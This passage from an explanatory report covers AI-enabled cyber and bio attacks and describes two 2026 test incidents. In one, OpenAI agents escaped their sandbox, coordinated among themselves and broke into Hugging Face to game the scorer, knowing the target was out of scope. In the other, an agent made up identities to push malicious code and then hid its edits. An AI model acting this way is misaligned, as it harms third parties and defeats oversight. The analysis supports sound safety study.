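The models in that test are now old, but AISI's figures allow a rough comparison for a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview. At $60 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $1,200. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts. If each attempt used at least the 30 million tokens needed to finish, the model used at least 100 million tokens per success. For the agent to be cheaper than an expert who always succeeds, a million tokens would have to cost less than $12. Carlini and colleagues paid about $3 for a million input tokens in one of their 2025 tests, but the strongest models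 usually cost more, and output costs more than input. The agent may well have been cheaper in April 2026, though probably not by a factor of a hundred.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

A real case from the second quarter of 2026 is better evidence of how little labour an attack can now take. A criminal, apparently after money, used one organisation's cloud systems to steal thousands of login credentials belonging to others. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes the campaign. Planning, building and running it took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

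The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and instruction files that served as playbooks. The agents then managed the scanning, fixed errors as they came up and kept changing internet addresses, all without an operator. The techniques were old, but CyberInsider reported that Google was struck by how fast and independently the agents combined them. According to ITPro, such speed and scale usually require a larger group with more resources.

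If the attacker's time was worth $60 an hour and the haul was 3,000 credentials (both numbers invented), the labour cost 12 cents per credential. The attacker may also have paid little for computing, because the attack ran on the victim's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a separate case in which someone used a leaked access token to start powerful graphics processors at the victim's expense. Both terms on the right-hand side of the condition can therefore be very small.

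It is less clear how much human work came before the six hours. ITPro counts the original break-in as part of that time, while SiliconANGLE treats it as an earlier step. According to CyberInsider, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic system to find and exploit new flaws against real targets in September. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

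### Accomplices who refuse or talk

Skilled helpers are also a danger to the person who hires them. They may refuse a job, steal the proceeds, boast to a friend, or get arrested and make a deal. Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) explains how such problems limit terrorist groups. Leaders have to delegate to people whose aims differ from their own. Some want more violence than the leaders think useful, and others want money. To keep control, leaders need accounts, reports and regular messages, all of which the police can find, so tighter control makes it harder to keep the group's activities secret.

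Replacing most of a team with AI agents could make an attack much safer for whoever ordered it, as well as saving wages, because fewer people could give it away. If each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of giving an operation away, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% with ten accomplices and 5% with one. Klein, of Anthropic, thought the work in the September 2025 espionage campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people.

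Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do this work, plotters would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

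This argument is weaker for ordinary computer crime, because members of a ransomware gang know they have joined a criminal group, whereas the soldiers had not joined the army to overthrow the government. Human accomplices probably restrain a criminal most when the plan would repel even other criminals, as shutting down a hospital might. The August 2025 extortionist threatened healthcare providers and emergency services, apparently without human accomplices who might have objected.

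AI models can refuse too. In the university test, Claude Code and the agent MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, which Lin and colleagues attribute to how they built and instructed it. A model's refusal is also less risky for the attacker than that of a person, who then knows about the plan and may go to the police. The attacker can reword the request and try again, and if the model was downloaded, no company will notice.

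An attacker who uses agents instead of accomplices still creates some of the paperwork that Shapiro describes, because agents run on written instructions and stored notes. The attacker can also be careless with those records. CyberInsider reported that Google found an exposed server with a reconnaissance platform called Recon, whose directories contained files named for agents' instructions, knowledge and memory.

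### The work that remains

Sceptics can reply that cheap attacks only move the bottleneck to work that agents don't do, most clearly turning a break-in into money. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals credentials on a large scale, either sells them or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. Such specialisation is older than AI agents. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, notes that some criminals break into networks and sell the access, while others write the malware or take the data.

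If the attackers in the table could collect from only 50 victims a year, they would choose the 20 large firms and 30 of the smaller ones, so the number of paying victims would grow by a factor of 2.5 instead of 11. Banks also make it harder to collect. Carlini and colleagues had a model set up a $500 transfer on a real bank's website, which took 11 clicks and seven entries and cost about $3. But the bank normally asks for a second confirmation before it pays anyone new, which would still have stopped a thief.

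This objection applies mainly to theft, because spies and saboteurs don't have to collect any money. Even when stolen data earns the thief nothing, the firm still has to clean up its systems.

Choosing targets also holds back spies more than thieves. The operators of the September 2025 campaign had to decide which organisations mattered to them, whereas thieves collecting credentials in bulk can take whatever a scan turns up. Models also help with the choice. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers have used them to chart who works in the finance and security departments of large companies, which frees the attackers' own people for strategy.

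How much checking an attacker still has to do depends on the kind of result. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page. Carlini and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail because the flaw doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. This is reasonable when a failed attempt costs a few cents and nobody notices it, but not against a bank, where one clumsy attempt may get the intruder locked out. Stolen passwords are the easiest to check, since software can try them. CyberInsider reported that the Recon platform could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

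Access to good models is also an obstacle, but criminals have several ways round it. Google found them using specialised middleware and automated sign-ups to get anonymous premium accounts, often by cycling through free trials. In early 2025 someone on a hacking forum offered purportedly stolen logins for 20 million OpenAI accounts, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. SiliconANGLE reported that Google also suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside other people's cloud systems, where no AI company can see the prompts. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, controls on access probably don't delay most attackers for long.

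The most hopeful objection is that defenders can use the same cheap agents. A firm that could never afford a penetration tester may be able to afford an agent at $18 an hour, and a software company can run agents on its code before attackers see it. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Large companies with their own security teams could well end up safer.

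Small ones may not, because somebody has to act on what the agent finds. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found in browser extensions to the developers. One replied and fixed the problem, and the others did not reply. The firms in the middle row of the table are in much the same position. They have become worth attacking, and many have nobody whose job is to read security reports.

### When attempts depend on money

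In the formula H = N × k × p × D, k is the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year. Both time and money limit it:

k = min(T / h, B / c)

T is the number of hours the attacker has in a year, and h is the hours of human work per attempt. B is the attacker's budget, and c is the cash cost of an attempt. The lower of the two limits, T/h and B/c, determines k.

Suppose an attacker has 2,000 hours and $20,000, and each attempt takes the time and money listed in the table. By hand, an attempt takes five hours and $2 of computing, so the attacker has enough time for 400 attempts and enough money for 10,000. Time is the limit, and k is 400. With an agent, an attempt takes six minutes and $20, so the attacker has enough time for 20,000 attempts but enough money for only 1,000. Money is then the limit, and k is 1,000.

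Unlike hours, money can grow during the year. An attempt on a firm in the middle row costs $20 in cash and brings in $80 on average. If the attacker spends the whole budget on such firms and reinvests the takings, the first 1,000 attempts pay for 4,000 more, and those pay for 16,000. By then only 5,000 of the 10,000 firms are left, so the attacker runs out of new targets before running out of money or time. An attacker working by hand could expand only by hiring accomplices, who bring their own risks. Reinvestment depends on collecting the money, so a slow cash-out would limit this growth too.

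When money is the limit, the total number of attempts, N × k, is the attackers' combined budget divided by c. Ten attackers with $20,000 each can make no more attempts than one with $200,000. Arresting nine small operators may therefore prevent fewer attempts than arresting one well-funded operator, and the number of attackers is a poor guide to the number of attacks. There must still be at least one attacker, because a person has to want the attack and put up the first $20,000.

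Safeguards that only waste time matter less to such attackers than measures that make attacks more expensive. These measures include closing fraudulent accounts, cutting off access to stolen computing power, and making software harder to break into, which lowers p so that each success takes more attempts. In the example, the 10,000 firms in the middle row would be safe again if an attempt cost more than $80.

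## Biology and chemistry: agents that carry out research steps

Unlike an intrusion, a chemical or biological weapon requires laboratory work. Agents can now also do much laboratory research, and experiments on harmless subjects, such as a glowing protein, show roughly where they still need people.

### From GPT-4 to robot laboratories

Boiko and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, built an early agent of this kind by giving GPT-4 tools for searching the web and technical documentation, running code and operating laboratory hardware. From a request in ordinary language, the agent designed and carried out a chemistry experiment. One of the researchers assisted with the experiments and oversaw them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the agent had a fixed set of tools and kept no memory beyond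 the experiment it was running.

Another system, ChemCrow, connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools and made selected compounds within a workflow that experts had designed. According to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), such work shows that agents can complete parts of the cycle of designing, making and testing in a limited apparatus, but not that they can replace a scientist.

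A much larger experiment connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Customers operate the laboratory's robots remotely through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the search for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the extracted contents of bacteria instead of living cells. Their test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has produced by its brightness.

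GPT-5 chose 78 recipes for each plastic plate, with four wells per recipe. Software checked that the design was complete and that the equipment could run it. Robots then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plate, usually for 20 hours, and measured the brightness. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. (OpenAI gives a figure of more than 36,000 for the six rounds, but that is the paper's total for the whole project.) The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best published one.

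People did more of the work than you would expect with an autonomous system. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. In the first round, identical wells gave very different results, so the staff changed several stock solutions and tested them by hand. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the record recipe. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that GPT-5's share of the improvement is unknown.

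Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. This error rate covers only the designs that passed the software check. The team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed that check.

Other laboratories have automated the same loop for different problems. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that agents connected to laboratory robots found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. At Berkeley, the A-Lab makes new materials overnight, with an AI agent that interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The lab also had to correct a 2023 paper that reported dozens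 of new materials, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

### Stage by stage

These laboratories depend on equipment that people have arranged for one kind of work. Robots that can use an ordinary laboratory are at a much earlier stage. In *WetRobo* (September 2026), an agent wrote its own programs to control a robot and learned to lift the lid of a Petri dish, take the cap off a bottle and open an incubator door. Biologists had to assemble the equipment first. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that improves from its own physical experience without retraining, but the paper too calls this a step toward automated discovery.

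Agents are much better at working with data. The agent in *Kosmos* (2025) starts with an objective and a dataset, repeatedly searches the literature, forms hypotheses and analyses the data, and then writes a report. The table divides a research programme into six general stages.

| Stage | Do agents do it alone? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Largely | The *Kosmos* agent searches the literature repeatedly as it works |
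| Design | Yes, within limits that people set | GPT-5 designed thousands of recipes, the first batch without any examples |
| Planning the procedure | In part | The 2023 chemistry agent planned its own experiments, but Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol |
| Ordering materials | Not in these experiments | GPT-5 suggested and ranked new ingredients, and people bought them |
| Bench work | Only in laboratories set up for robots | Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured what people had loaded |
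| Interpreting results | Where the measurement is simple | GPT-5 learned from brightness readings, but outsiders found problems in the A-Lab's claims |

Of the research steps, design has perhaps advanced the most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange describes AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that worked in the laboratory. The most unusual one differed by 7% from anything known in nature.

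A good design is of little use to someone who can't make it. Suppose a project needs all six stages, and a novice succeeds at the bench work 5% of the time, about the share who finished the core tasks in the 2025 trial with 153 novices. If an agent is 90% reliable at each of the other five stages, the project succeeds about 3% of the time. A perfect agent would raise that to 5%, while keeping the agent at 90% and doubling the novice's success rate would raise it to about 6%. Hacking has no stage that the agent has to hand over to a beginner.

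### Skill that is hard to write down

Much of the difficulty of bench work comes from its reliance on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives examples from growing cells, such as how to angle a pipette away from the wall of a tube, or how a contaminated culture smells before anything looks wrong under a microscope. A novice who misses the smell may lose the whole culture, because a single stray bacterium can take it over within hours. A language model can explain all this beforehand, but it can't detect the smell during the work.

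Written procedures also work differently in different places. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that users have to adapt them to the local water, equipment and reagents. In a harmless example from the Ginkgo experiment, the cheapest recipe produced about ten times as much protein in a small tube as on the robots' plates, probably because more oxygen reached the mixture in the tube.

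In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who conducted an oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, says that access to technology is not what makes these weapons hard to produce. She thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from how easy the technology is to buy.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success is good evidence that a determined person can carry out difficult chemistry, but we can't tell from one success how many others failed. It is weaker evidence about biology, because biological contaminants can multiply,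 unlike chemical impurities. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects language models to replace some knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. A model may well work out from a description why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague, but it can't give a novice the manual skill to carry the experiment out. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* summarises, found that a model's success at answering questions did not reliably carry over to laboratory work.

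### Robots and suppliers

If laboratory work depends on manual skill, robots might make that skill unnecessary. Customers of a cloud laboratory, for example, don't need to know how to use a pipette. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* raises the possibility that automation and standard procedures will erode the skill barrier, though it also notes that the physical side of biology is hard to automate.

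Contract laboratories seem to shift the need for skill from the customer to their own staff more than they remove it. The staff still need to know how to do the work, or at least how to make a robot do it. In the Ginkgo experiment, it was the staff who noticed that ingredients were coming out of solution and fixed the problem. The customer relies on the laboratory's skill, and the laboratory can refuse the order.

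How much protection this gives depends on what the supplier can see. An accomplice usually knows the plan, while a supplier may know only that somebody wants routine work done. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* makes this point about the company's own users, saying that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Automated checks don't necessarily help. The software in the Ginkgo experiment checked whether a design was valid and physically possible, but not what it was for.

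The model's developer can refuse too. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations have to apply for the version with looser safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids this check, but whoever runs the laboratory can still refuse them.

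People who own a laboratory don't have to worry about such a supplier. A cheap robot that could do general bench work would put many more people in that position, but a robot that opens bottles is still far from being able to do that work.

### What developers found in 2026

A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold for biology and chemistry if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

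The company reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September. Outside experts who used the model to plan an attack on paper produced scenarios that they rated largely feasible. Anthropic's own science fellows, given similar instructions, produced scenarios that were only marginally feasible and had large gaps in the procedures. The model sometimes guessed at quantities or got the scale wrong by a factor of ten, and people who knew the field were more likely to catch these mistakes. This suggests that much of the feasibility of the experts' plans came from the experts themselves.

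In a defensive exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and the others had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. This suggests that a model can supply much of a specialist's knowledge at the planning stage, though the exercise is weak evidence about results in a field because it involved so few teams and no actual plants.

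In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours, or two working days, for one of two research problems. On the problem about bacteriophages, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But the graders still doubted that the work would succeed, and no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

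Anthropic attributes part of this to poor judgement. Mythos 5.2 cites loosely relevant papers and overestimates how new small variations are. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September judgement, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests, only three of them for chemistry. It also criticises the company for not asking outsiders to check the biology results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, there is an outside report, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers tasks such as writing code to operate a laboratory robot. OpenAI treats that model as High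 in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical.

Most of this evidence concerns people working with a model. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on two long planning tasks in virology, where it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. Those tasks are closer to autonomous research, but they stop before any laboratory work.

### Where people are harder to replace

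A hacking agent often learns within seconds whether a command worked, but at Ginkgo, GPT-5 usually had to wait 20 hours for a mixture to incubate. Robots can test thousands of mixtures at once, but the agent must wait for one experiment to finish before using its results to design the next. Also, few dangerous experiments have results that can be measured as quickly and safely as those of the glowing protein experiment.

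Human attention is less of a limit once a robotic laboratory exists. Smith and colleagues report that materials, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments there, so money would limit the number of attempts, as it does for agents that attack networks. But people still have to stock the laboratory and keep it running, and any of them might notice something suspicious and report it. Someone who breaks into companies by running an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't face that risk.

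The assumption that a person supplies the intent is also safer here, because an agent that starts an attack nobody ordered could use only what people had loaded into the robotic laboratory's machines, whereas on a network it may already have all the access it needs. GPT-5 did once exceed its limits at Ginkgo, when it tried to override the required amount of one ingredient to make room for others. This overfilled the wells on a plate, and the team changed the software check to prevent a repeat.

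States are the main exception, though mostly in terms of skill. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme has its own laboratories and technicians, so it doesn't depend on an outside supplier that could refuse to do its bench work. But it may lack one of the few specialists who can tell which approach will work. If an AI system had that specialist's judgement, the programme would no longer need to recruit a person who might refuse, though many people would still be involved in the attack.

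## July 2026: an attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had wanted the break-in, unlike an attack by a state weapons programme or a ransomware gang.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open connection to the internet.

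Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report was written by two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR was not paid. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove confidential details, though METR judged that any unmarked cuts were unimportant to its conclusions.

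### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI started the runs on 7 July with at least tens of thousands of agents. By the next day, some had got out onto the internet and found a way to leave each other messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, which had carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

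The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, collected passwords and keys for many of the company's systems, and downloaded four private collections of source code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with stronger safeguards.

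Hugging Face noticed the intruders and had locked them out by 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew where the agents had come from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company correctly reported that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. But it still referred to an attacker who owned the agents, and wondered whether this attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. It also reported the case to the police. This was reasonable, because a person had been behind every known case until then.

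On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own research systems led it to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI connected that activity with the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. When OpenAI learned what its agents had done, the attack had been over for a week and Hugging Face had announced it four days earlier.

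There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal system, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed that system in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing.

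### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. These four causes make most sense as steps in one process.

The process starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the model scored well by cheating, the training makes cheating more likely. This is the problem of the cleaning robot that blinds itself so that it finds no mess. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward. OpenAI later found that complex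 cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The test then gave the model a strong reason to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some of these are probably impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent could have reported that a task seemed impossible and stopped, but these agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing power to continue for days.

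Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, although agents with unsolved tasks also ran longer and so had more time to find it.

OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks this is why agents that should have been alone started to cooperate. Agents that read the board found requests, warnings and assignments from others. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

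Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another acknowledged the same limit but disregarded it: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems, because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as the authorisation a person would normally give and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

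Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Others joined but kept some limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Yet METR searched the transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of those reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

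### The answers or the grading

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August report also describes agents that aimed to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents focused more on how the test was scored than on finding the solutions.

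Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without hacking the target. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they expected to fail even with the right flag. They thought Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or the records of earlier attempts, from which they could learn how to make a cheat pass.

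METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure that all could use | 66 |
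| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The exact shares are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, which METR had caught making other mistakes during the investigation. The two main categories are also hard to separate, because an agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have wanted either the answer or a clue about the scoring. Still, METR's general finding fits the fact that many agents already had their flags.

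OpenAI's own summary partly supports METR. It describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because they were still worried about the scorer. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it affects the remedy. Keeping the solutions off the internet would help with an agent looking for the answer, but would do nothing about one that already has it and is looking for a way to get away with cheating.

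The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

A thief attacks when they expect to take more than the attack will cost in labour and computing, and a company can use that rule to guess whether it is worth robbing. Hugging Face could not have used it here, because the agents had misjudged what they stood to gain, were not paying for the computing, and targeted the company on a guess that some files might be there.

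### The AI Security Institute's incident

Agents run by AISI also attacked outsiders that month, as OpenAI's had. AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, describes 122 runs of seven models, carried out to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

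Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This isn't a reliable rate, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases people's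 vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with ordinary safety training didn't need to be told. Its staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the unauthorised activity had gone on for up to three days.

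Impossible tasks explain part of this incident too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. But in others, the agent attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Removing impossible tasks from tests would therefore probably make such attacks rarer but not end them.

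AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it mistook a real maintainer for a character in an exercise, that is less worrying than knowingly deceiving someone. But many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the exercise, so the same mistake does not explain what they did.

### An engineering failure or a warning

People drew very different conclusions from the Hugging Face attack. One reading is that it was an ordinary engineering failure on a large scale. OpenAI had told its models to hack, removed the filters, set some tasks that may have been unsolvable, and relied on a sandbox with undiscovered flaws. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* has a section headed "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

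OpenAI's later experiments give this reading some support. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Its technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances.

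OpenAI has an interest in this reading because it suggests that the products it sells are much safer than the agents in the test. It may also benefit from appearing to have extraordinarily capable models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and noted that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

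The other reading is that the attack was a small preview of AI systems taking power from people. OpenAI leans partly toward this reading, calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that people used to dismiss warnings about AI because the warnings depended on someone "magically" getting billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means.

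People who worry about AI takeover have long predicted some of what the agents did. An agent with almost any goal will find access, information and allies useful, and two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in credentials or infrastructure for general use. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked on whatever might help the group. They continued after recognising that they should not, and none of them told a person.

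But a takeover would also require aims that go beyond a test. Nothing in either account suggests that the agents wanted to control Hugging Face or keep running after their tasks ended. METR found that they tried hard to fool the automated scorer but only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, though it warned that it could have missed more serious cases. The agents also got in each other's way. One complained on the board that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

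The engineering reading explains well how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company. Metasploit, the hacking toolkit that critics compared with Claude in 2025, would have stayed where it was if left running on a computer with an open internet connection. AISI's incident is also hard to blame on OpenAI's sandbox, since it happened at another organisation and mostly involved another company's model. A fault in how developers train such models is a more likely common cause.

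Both incidents took place in hacking tests with important safeguards switched off. They are strong evidence that agents can carry out an attack nobody ordered, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI apparently did not think a better sandbox would be enough. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

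### The formula when N is zero

Nobody at OpenAI was willing to attack Hugging Face, so N in the formula H = N × k × p × D was zero. The formula therefore predicts no harm, however skilled the agents were.

OpenAI's testers did tell the agents to hack something, but they named a different target. Counting them as attackers to preserve the formula would mean counting everyone who runs a hacking test, and it would lead to the wrong remedies. Account bans and threats of arrest work by stopping people who want to do harm, and these testers wanted to measure a risk.

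It makes more sense to add a second term for attacks that nobody ordered:

H = N × k × p × D + M × q × p′ × D′

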